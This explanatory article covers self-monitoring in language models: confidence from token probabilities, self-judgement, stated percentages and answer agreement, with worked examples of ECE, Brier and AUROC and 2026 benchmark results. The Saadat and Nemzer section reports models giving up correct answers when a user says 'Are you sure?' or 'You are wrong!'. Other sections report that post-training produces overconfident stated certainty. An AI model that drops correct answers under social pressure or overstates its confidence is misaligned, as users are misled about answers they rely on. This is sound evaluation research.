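# Can Language Models Predict Their Own Failures? Confidence, Answer Agreement and Abstention, and Their Limits in Small Models

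## What it means for a model to predict its own failure, and how this is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. People use these models to answer questions, and some of the answers are wrong but read just like the right ones. Predicting a model's failures means estimating how likely each answer is to be wrong before anyone has checked it. The estimate may use outside help, such as a second model or a search engine, or it may rely on the model alone. A self-monitoring signal is any quantity that comes from the model itself and is used to estimate whether its answer is correct. The main signals are the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, a confidence level stated in the model's output,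 the agreement among several answers to the same question, and patterns in the model's internal activations.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole answer y to a question x is a product, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, take as the most basic confidence signal:

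p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every answer has a probability, whether or not anyone asks for it. This is the chance that the model would write exactly that string of words, not the chance that the string is true. For example, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are equally correct replies when asked for Australia's capital, but they have different probabilities.

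The program usually draws each token at random rather than always picking the most probable one, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable candidates. In effect, it raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10% at T = 1, these become about 91, 7 and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 52, 28 and 20% at T = 2. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the first token. At any temperature above zero, the same question can produce different answers on different attempts, so a model's success on a question is the share of its attempts that are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early and much-cited study from the AI company Anthropic, measured this share by drawing 30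 answers to each question at temperature 1.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. The Anthropic models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. Models with up to about 14 billion count as small and run on ordinary hardware. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) ran eleven of them, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one MacBook Air.

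A base model is trained only to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions (instruction tuning), often adding reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of reply that human raters prefer. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's summary of the literature, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even where accuracy improves. Rescaling the model's probabilities can correct some of this harm. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model's probabilities matched its accuracy poorly, and that a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely corrected the mismatch on three different tests.

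Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write a long thinking trace before answering. Because this trace separates the question from the answer, it matters more when one measures the model's prediction of its own failure.

### Before, during and after the answer

Before a model starts writing, one can estimate the chance that an attempt at the question will succeed. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write this as P(correct | question). Once the model has finished, one can estimate the chance that this particular attempt succeeded, written as P(correct | question, trace, answer). Kadavath and colleagues had used a similar pair of measures. A trained add-on to the model computes P(IK), for "I know", from the question alone. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true" when shown one of its own proposed answers and asked whether that answer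 is correct.

If a model gets a question right on six attempts in ten, the best forecast before answering is 0.6 for every attempt, so it cannot separate the four failures from the six successes. An early signal can therefore pick out errors only through differences between questions. A late signal can, at least in principle, be high for the six successes and low for the four failures. A high chance of success also does not imply knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it names integers at random.

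The early estimate is useful because it is fast. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), it took 25 to 44 milliseconds, while an estimate that had to wait for the response took tens to hundreds of seconds. A system can use the early estimate to look something up or decline the question before generating an answer. The late estimates in that study were clearly better, however, and stated confidence shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for their probability of success before and after answering. The later figure was better in nearly all settings, mostly by a modest margin. The largest gain was in mathematics, where much of the work happens between the question and the answer.

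Signals taken while the model is still answering fall between these two cases. Kale cites earlier studies in which probes detected information about correctness at intermediate stages, before the final answer. Probes are small trained predictors that read a model's internal activations.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it does not measure confidence. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical level. A model can be calibrated without discriminating at all. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the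 time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number nₖ of answers in it:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Zero is perfect. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome cᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

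Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Discrimination has a measure of its own, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In spite of the name it is easy to state. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; the AUROC, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it, is how often you win. With s for the confidence score, and with ties counting half:

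AUROC = P(s(right) > s(wrong)) + ½ × P(s(right) = s(wrong))

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 700 right. Model A states 70% confidence every time. Model B states 95% confidence on 600 questions and gets 540 of them right. On the other 400, it states 85% confidence and gets 160 right.

All of A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. B is slightly overconfident in its first group (0.95 against 0.90) and much more so in its second (0.85 against 0.40), so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.21. The AUROC compares all 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. With A every pair is a tie, which gives 0.5. With B the right answer has higher confidence in 540 × 240 = 129,600 pairs, the two tie in 70,800, and the wrong answer has higher confidence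 in 9,600. Counting each tie as half gives 165,000 out of 210,000, or about 0.79.

A therefore has a perfect ECE and B a poor one, but B is more useful for finding errors. If a reviewer has time to check 400 of the 1,000 answers, she can check the 400 to which B gave 85% confidence and find 240 of the 300 errors. With A, she has no reason to choose one answer over another and can expect to find 120.

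| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found in 400 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 | about 120 |
| Model B | 70% | 0.21 | 0.233 | 0.79 | 240 |
| Model B, relabelled | 70% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.79 | 240 |

In the last row, someone who knows B's record reads every "95%" as 90% and every "85%" as 40%. This removes the calibration error but leaves the ranking unchanged. Shen proves that any strictly increasing relabelling of the confidence values preserves the AUROC and every available trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. No relabelling can help A, because all its answers would still share a single confidence value.

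The Brier score, where lower is better, also ranks A ahead of the original B. The score reflects both properties, and *EpiCaR* (2026) notes the standard way of splitting it into calibration, resolution (how far the groups differ from one another in accuracy) and the uncertainty of the task. B's score is 0.0825 for miscalibration, minus 0.06 for resolution, plus 0.21 for the task, which comes to 0.2325. Its miscalibration adds more to the score than its resolution subtracts. The total doesn't show that miscalibration is easy to correct while good resolution is hard to achieve.

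Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable than calibration and less useful in deployment, because a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its AUROC. Yona and colleagues want evaluators to put discrimination first. Calibration matters more to a person who sees one answer from B marked "85%" and has nothing else to go on, because she will be badly misled. For finding errors, discrimination seems more important, because B's calibration is easy to repair. The repair requires questions with known answers, similar to those the model will face (Shen set aside 200 for each task). Without them, only the raw confidences are available.

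### What each measure leaves out

ECE depends on how answers are binned. Suppose a model gives 500 answers at 82% confidence, of which 92% are right, and 500 at 88%, of which 78% are right. In a single bin from 80 to 90%, the two errors cancel and the ECE is 0, but with bins half as wide it is 0.10. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, while Shen used ten bins of equal width, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Bins with few answers also inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 80% confidence, the share that are right will differ from 80% by about 7 points on average through chance alone. These differences do not cancel across bins because the formula takes absolute values.

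A model can get a very good Brier score without being able to tell which of its answers are right. If it gets 2% of a hard test right and gives 2% confidence for every answer, it scores about 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in their smallest models, which had low Brier scores on programming problems because their attempts were almost always wrong.

AUROC suits signals with a crude or arbitrary scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for that reason, since stated confidence is often too high or too low overall and agreement among five sampled answers can only change in steps of a fifth. But AUROC averages over the whole ranking, and someone who plans to trust only the most confident answers needs to know how reliable those answers are. In the example, 60 of B's errors have its highest confidence, so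 no confidence cut-off brings B's error rate among accepted answers below 10%. An AUROC can be judged against published results on realistic factual questions, which Yona and colleagues surveyed and found to cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

### How a test can mislead

When a model's confidence hardly varies, its ECE depends mostly on its accuracy. For a constant confidence c, ECE equals |c − accuracy|, so an overconfident model's ECE falls as its accuracy rises, even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Shen's small models come close to this case, with a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters had an accuracy of 25.5% and an ECE of 0.687, while the 12-billion version had 89.2% and 0.068. Despite its lower ECE, the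 larger model's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.509, compared with 0.516 for the smaller model, and chance is 0.5.

AUROC also depends on accuracy, though less obviously. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and its lucky guesses look just like its unlucky ones, so no signal could separate them. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) derives a more general result from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies judgements under noise: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends heavily on how well the subject does the task itself. A low AUROC in a weak model may therefore reflect poor task performance more than a specific failure of self-monitoring. The paper recommends meta-d′, a measure from psychology that puts the quality of confidence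 judgements on the same scale as task performance. Few studies of language models use it, and comparisons of AUROC between models of very different accuracy call for some caution.

All these measures also require knowing which answers are right. A program usually grades free-text answers, and it makes mistakes. Random mistakes pull the AUROC towards 0.5. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) puts the average shift at |1 − 2A| / N per wrong label, where A is the true AUROC and N is the number of answers, half of them right. With 1,000 answers, a true AUROC of 0.80 and 50 wrong labels, the measured AUROC would average 0.77, but an unlucky set of mistakes can shift it much further.

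Grading errors that correlate with the confidence signal are worse, because they can change which method appears to win. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) scored eight confidence methods with seven different graders, over four models and four datasets, and the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. They traced the problem to answer length. The probability of an answer shrinks with every added token, and graders that count overlapping words also tend to mark long answers down. A correct but wordy answer therefore gets low confidence and is marked wrong, so the signal seems to have caught an error. Under such graders, answer length alone did about as well as more sophisticated methods, but it came last when another language model did the grading. Language-model graders also agreed best with human annotators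 on 450 hand-checked answers. Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model both as the grader and as part of the signal, because its errors would then affect both.

Sometimes the test questions are flawed. Shen found that in his version of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built on popular misconceptions, the correct option came first in all 817 items. A program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, always choosing the first one scored 24.8%.

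There remains plain chance, and for AUROC it is larger than many readers of results tables will expect. Suppose a signal carries no information and no two scores tie. With n₁ right and n₀ wrong answers, the variance formula in *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020), a statistics paper from another field, then gives a standard error of

√( (n₀ + n₁ + 1) / (12 × n₀ × n₁) )

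For 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the standard error is about 0.058. A useless signal will then score between 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests, so an AUROC of 0.60 from a hundred answers does not show that a signal works. Adding questions helps less if the model rarely errs. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of 0.018 with 500 errors, but 0.042 with only 50. More accurate models therefore need longer tests to establish whether they can predict their own errors. The larger Gemma model's AUROC of 0.509 is based on about 137 wrong answers and has a standard error of roughly 0.026, which rules out strong discrimination but not a weak signal of up to about 0.56.

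Hanley and McNeil give a longer formula for the standard error of the AUROC when a signal does carry information. A medical study, *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, applies it to an expected AUROC of 0.75 with 41 patients in one group and 152 in the other, and gets a standard error of about 0.047. For Model B on 1,000 questions, the formula gives 0.014. If B had answered only 100 questions with the same proportion of correct answers, the standard error would be 0.046. The 95% interval around its AUROC of 0.79 would then run from about 0.70 to 0.88, which covers the whole range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature. Two signals compared on the same answers share some of this noise, so the difference between their AUROCs can be less noisy than either AUROC alone.

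## Confidence taken from word probabilities, self-judgement and the model's own statements

### The probability of an answer

The cheapest self-monitoring signal is the probability of the answer itself, because the program has already computed it by the time the answer is complete. A product of many token probabilities soon becomes a tiny number, so researchers usually take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

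log p(y | x) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

This sum can only fall as the answer grows. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer one of 0.12, though the longer answer may be just as likely to be true. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, n:

(1 / n) × log p(y | x)

Undoing the logarithm then gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. But this length-normalized score gives every token the same weight, although most tokens in a sentence make no claim. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital with the single word "Sydney", at a probability of 0.40. If it instead writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and gives each of the other five words 0.99, the score rises to 0.85, even though the probability of "Sydney" is still 0.40. *An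 Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) mentions later variants that give less weight to tokens that matter little to the meaning.

Word probabilities can also understate a model's confidence when the same answer can be worded in several ways. A model that almost always names Canberra may divide its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and a dozen longer versions, leaving each with a low probability. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by listing lettered options under each question and having the model answer with only a letter. The model was less well calibrated when it had to copy out the text of the chosen option instead.

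Their four base models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The multiple-choice tests included BIG Bench, a large collaborative collection of tasks, and MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects. When the answer options were lettered, larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases, and including a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) improved calibration further. The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA and on LogiQA, a reasoning test that was hard for them. Across the BIG Bench tasks, however, a model's accuracy on a task did not indicate how well calibrated it was on that task.

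When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. This variation matters more for finding errors because it is closer to checking a single answer. A model can choose among ordinary lettered options by comparing them with one another, but to use "none of the above" well, it has to judge each option on its own.

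Another way to handle differences in wording is to add up the probabilities of all the answers that mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration this way and found that base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated as long as they answered immediately. They became systematically underconfident when they first reasoned through a mathematics problem.

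### Asking the model to judge its own answer

For open questions without lettered options, Kadavath and colleagues turned the truth of an answer into a multiple-choice question of its own. The prompt shows the question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false. The model doesn't need to write anything, since one can simply read off the probability of each option as the next piece of text. With r for this request, and with the two options rescaled to sum to one:

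P(True) = p("(A)" | x, y, r) / [ p("(A)" | x, y, r) + p("(B)" | x, y, r) ]

The length of the answer no longer lowers the score mechanically, and different wordings of the same answer no longer compete with each other.

The first test used answers written by people, the right option and a randomly chosen wrong one from each BIG Bench question. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on these, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. It found its own answers harder to judge. Kadavath and colleagues drew these from five tasks: TriviaQA (trivia questions), LAMBADA (supplying a missing word in a story), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and plain arithmetic. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty solved examples largely corrected the calibration but improved the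 AUROC less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped considerably on the short-answer tasks, and less on GSM8K and HumanEval.

With these aids, answers given a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that checking improves faster than answering as models grow. They also found that smaller models' answers are easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model does the judging, so the difference grew even though larger models had a harder task in judging their own answers.

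With P(True), the same model produces and judges the answer, so false information the model has learned can lead it both to give a wrong answer and to judge that answer true. Better prompts can improve calibration, but they can't supply missing knowledge.

### Forecasting before there is an answer

P(IK) needs only the question, and its target is the model's success rate:

P(IK)(x) ≈ (number of right answers among 30 attempts) / 30

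Kadavath and colleagues added a small output unit to the model that reads the last token of the question and returns a number between 0 and 1. They trained the unit and the whole model together on labelled questions. If 20 of the model's 30 attempts at a question were right, the training set contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The training loss for this mixture is lowest when the output is two thirds, so the unit learns a success rate from yes-or-no labels. The researchers also tried having the model write its forecast as a percentage, but dropped the idea after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

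The larger models' forecasts were very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions. Transfer to other kinds of task was a harder test. The following table gives the 52-billion-parameter model's results after training on TriviaQA alone and after training on the first four tasks together. Neither training set included GSM8K.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
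|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the forecaster ranked arithmetic problems even better than trivia questions, but its numbers were well off. On LAMBADA it gave low forecasts almost everywhere and got a Brier score of 0.431, when a forecast of 50% for every question would have scored 0.25. So a forecaster can carry over some of its ranking to a new task while its numerical level becomes useless there. Transfer improved with model size, and training on more varied tasks helped a good deal, even on GSM8K. (The Brier scores for GSM8K flatter the method, because the model got most of those problems wrong.)

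Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is for any model. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 trivia questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477 on the same two sets. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but only by about six percentage points, which suggests that much of the signal reflects general difficulty.

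The forecast also responded to material in the prompt, although training had used only bare questions. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer came first. Hints for GSM8K problems also raised the forecast. Even misleading hints raised it, though less than good ones did.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

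Nearly all of these results come from base models, but most people use models that have been trained further. Kadavath and colleagues warned that their methods might work less well on those models. OpenAI's GPT-4 report is the best-known early example of post-training harming calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still cite it for that claim in 2026. Newer models show the same effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8% while ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.48. If the tuned model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been about 96%. The six smaller models followed the same pattern, with ECE between 0.02 and 0.07 before tuning and between 0.33 and 0.66 after it.

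This could have several causes. Kadavath and colleagues attributed it to reinforcement learning, which concentrates a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, following Kalai and colleagues, add that most tests give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess can only help, and training towards such tests rewards confident guessing. They also report that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own than when a user supplies it. If so, the chat format itself adds to a model's overconfidence when it judges its own replies.

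RLHF can't be the whole cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) studied a related ability, drawing random outcomes with prescribed probabilities, and measured how far the results differed from the target. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers published every stage of training, the distance grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning (imitating example replies), 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. The gap also appeared in a Mistral model whose developers describe no RLHF stage. These results concern sampling rather than confidence, but both depend on a model keeping its probability spread over several options, and in OLMo-2 that spread had already worsened after supervised fine-tuning.

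The ECE figures don't show how serious the damage is. Rescaling may repair it. Adjusting a single temperature setting largely did so for the RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested, though they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do harm that rescaling can't undo. The MMLU-Pro results include no AUROC, so they don't show whether the tuned models had become worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

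### Asking the model for a number

The third signal is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. This doesn't require token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to express its uncertainty in words. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2023 that no training was necessary and that, in models trained with RLHF, stated confidence could be better than token probabilities. Meyer and colleagues recount that broader evaluations soon showed these statements to be systematically overconfident and heavily dependent on the prompt, and that no way of asking was best in all cases.

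ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, give a clear example of the procedure. Their prompt asks for a reply in a fixed format with two fields, a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, and explains that 100 means certain and 25 is the level of a random guess. A program then extracts both fields. Some replies contain no usable letter, often because a model refused to quote from a copyrighted book. Leaving these out would flatter models that refuse the hard questions, so the researchers counted each as a random answer with 25% confidence. That is a reasonable rule, but it also means that part of a model's score can describe the researchers' choice instead of the model's confidence.

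Stated confidence values tend to cluster. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst performer of the fifteen models in that study, gave values either near 25% or between 80 and 100% for nearly all its answers. The lower cluster is probably partly due to the prompt, which mentions 25. Clustering is even stronger in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Clustering harms discrimination because it produces ties. If a model gives a confidence of 95 for nine answers in ten, that value can at best separate the remaining tenth from the rest.

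Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, used the whole confidence range in the same test, and its share of right answers rose steadily with its stated confidence.

### The signals side by side

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues compared the signals directly by putting the same 100 TriviaQA questions to two current models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave an answer and a confidence figure. A second request asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers call this P(True) too, but the model writes the number out, so it is a confidence stated after answering rather than a token probability. They also asked each question three more times and used the share of new answers that matched the original as an agreement score.

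| Model | Signal | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Confidence stated afterwards | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Confidence stated with the answer | 0.937 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Confidence stated afterwards | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.061 |
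| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement with three samples | 0.790 | 0.144 | 0.148 |

The AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet are well above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found typical, but they rest on only nine and eight errors. AUROC is an average over pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so each of DeepSeek's nine errors accounts for one ninth of it. If one of them had moved from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top, the AUROC would have dropped to about 0.85. The lead of stated confidence over agreement, 0.19 for DeepSeek, corresponds to fewer than two such moves. The smaller differences in the table, such as Sonnet's 0.937 against 0.959, mean very little.

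Agreement was weak partly because four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight were repeated in all three new samples, so they tied with the best-supported right answers. Three samples also allow only four different scores. A sample this small is a poor basis for agreement, and we can infer little from it about how agreement does with ten or twenty samples. Averaging agreement with stated confidence raised DeepSeek's AUROC to 0.973 and lowered Sonnet's to 0.926, but the 95% intervals for both changes included zero.

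Grading mattered about as much as the choice of signal. An automatic comparison with the reference answers first marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Sonnet's as wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked these by hand and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. They also dropped one disputed question, on the origin of French fries, for both models. In one case the reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, while the model had correctly given eight. A grading mistake like this looks the same in the data as a confident error by the model. The researchers checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answer that the program had accepted would have stayed in the data as a right one.

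### Changing the wording, and challenging the answer

A model's stated confidence depends partly on how one asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept the 99 remaining questions and answers fixed and asked for the after-the-fact confidence again in two ways. One prompt asked for the chance of being right on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other for the chance of being wrong, which they subtracted from one. The scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. For a user who accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the new wording alone changed the decision on four to nine of the 99 answers. Neither wording was consistently better. The first raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, and both lowered Sonnet's, from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. With so few errors, these AUROC changes could easily be noise. The shifts in the scores are firmer evidence because they don't depend on the number of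 errors.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answers, and post-training again seems to make the problem worse. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's older Llama 2 models on paraphrases of the same questions. Differences between paraphrases accounted for a larger share of uncertainty in the chat version than in the base version. The base version was already well calibrated on single paraphrases, so averaging over many added little.

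Users rarely ask a model for its confidence as a percentage. They are more likely to write "Are you sure?", and ideally the model would then keep its right answers and revise its wrong ones. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested this on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, with three separate follow-ups to each first answer: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" and a request for a confidence figure from 1 to 100. The table gives the number of right answers out of 200.

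| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 gave up 72 of its 133 right answers after the mild question and corrected only 6 wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 10 wrong answers and gave up 9 right ones after the same question, but it gave up 93 right answers after the flat contradiction. Gemini 3 Pro kept nearly all its answers. Differences this large are unlikely to be noise, and the reversal between GPT-5.2 and Claude suggests that the reaction depends more on conversational habits than on any estimate of whether the answer is right. Changing an answer under pressure was a poor sign of error in two of the four models, though newer versions may react differently.

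Saadat and Nemzer's confidence results are less useful, because of how they scored them. A model earned x points for a right answer with confidence x and lost x points for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score is

x × p − x × (1 − p) = x × (2p − 1)

Whenever p is above one half, the expected score is highest at x = 100, so the rule rewards a model for claiming certainty about answers that are only 60% likely to be right. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13,795 points, and Saadat and Nemzer credit it with the best calibration. But it had 169 right and 31 wrong answers, so it would have scored 13,800 by saying "100" every time. Its score is therefore compatible with confidence that carried no information about which answers were right. GPT-5.2 and Claude would have scored 6,600 and 6,200 by always saying "100", but they scored 8,543 and 7,876, so their confidence did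 carry such information, which the ranking doesn't show.

### How well calibrated are the models of 2026?

The most widely reported figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and a confidence figure. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* publishes the accuracy together with a root-mean-square calibration error, a relative of ECE that squares the gaps and so punishes large ones more:

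RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ)² )

When the test first appeared, the models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. By the autumn of 2026 the best accuracy was 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39%. Much of this drop in calibration error follows from higher accuracy alone rather than better self-monitoring, since a model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error of about 100% minus its accuracy. The table compares the published errors with this baseline for several models in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale's figures of May 2026.

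| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |

Gemini's calibration was barely better than that of a model claiming certainty every time. GPT-5.4 Pro did clearly better, but so had its predecessor. An earlier version of the article *Humanity's Last Exam*, with Scale's figures from February 2026, lists GPT-5 Pro at 31.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 49. That error is 19 points below the always-certain level, compared with 18 points for GPT-5.4 Pro, so the newer model's lower calibration error reflects its higher accuracy. Better calibration is still possible at similar accuracy. The second-placed entry on Scale's leaderboard had almost the same accuracy as Gemini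 3.1 Pro Preview, 46.5%, and a calibration error of only 20.

These figures probably exaggerate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use. The organizers kept only questions that several leading models had answered wrongly, often without any sign of difficulty. Some of the reference answers are also wrong, so a correct answer given with confidence can be counted as a confident error. According to Wikipedia, FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the organizers partly replicated this finding.

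ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote their own 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of famous books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. A guesser who always says 25% scores 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse than that, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite last at 0.367. Within each model generation the larger model had the better score. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point: its score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

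A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, though, and the volunteer was less accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer got 70.5% right (66% averaged over the four categories) and would have scored above 0.20 with a constant confidence at either level. Varying the confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by only 0.04. The volunteer seems to have been better at judging which answers to trust, although part of the larger improvement comes from having more errors to flag, and one volunteer is a weak baseline.

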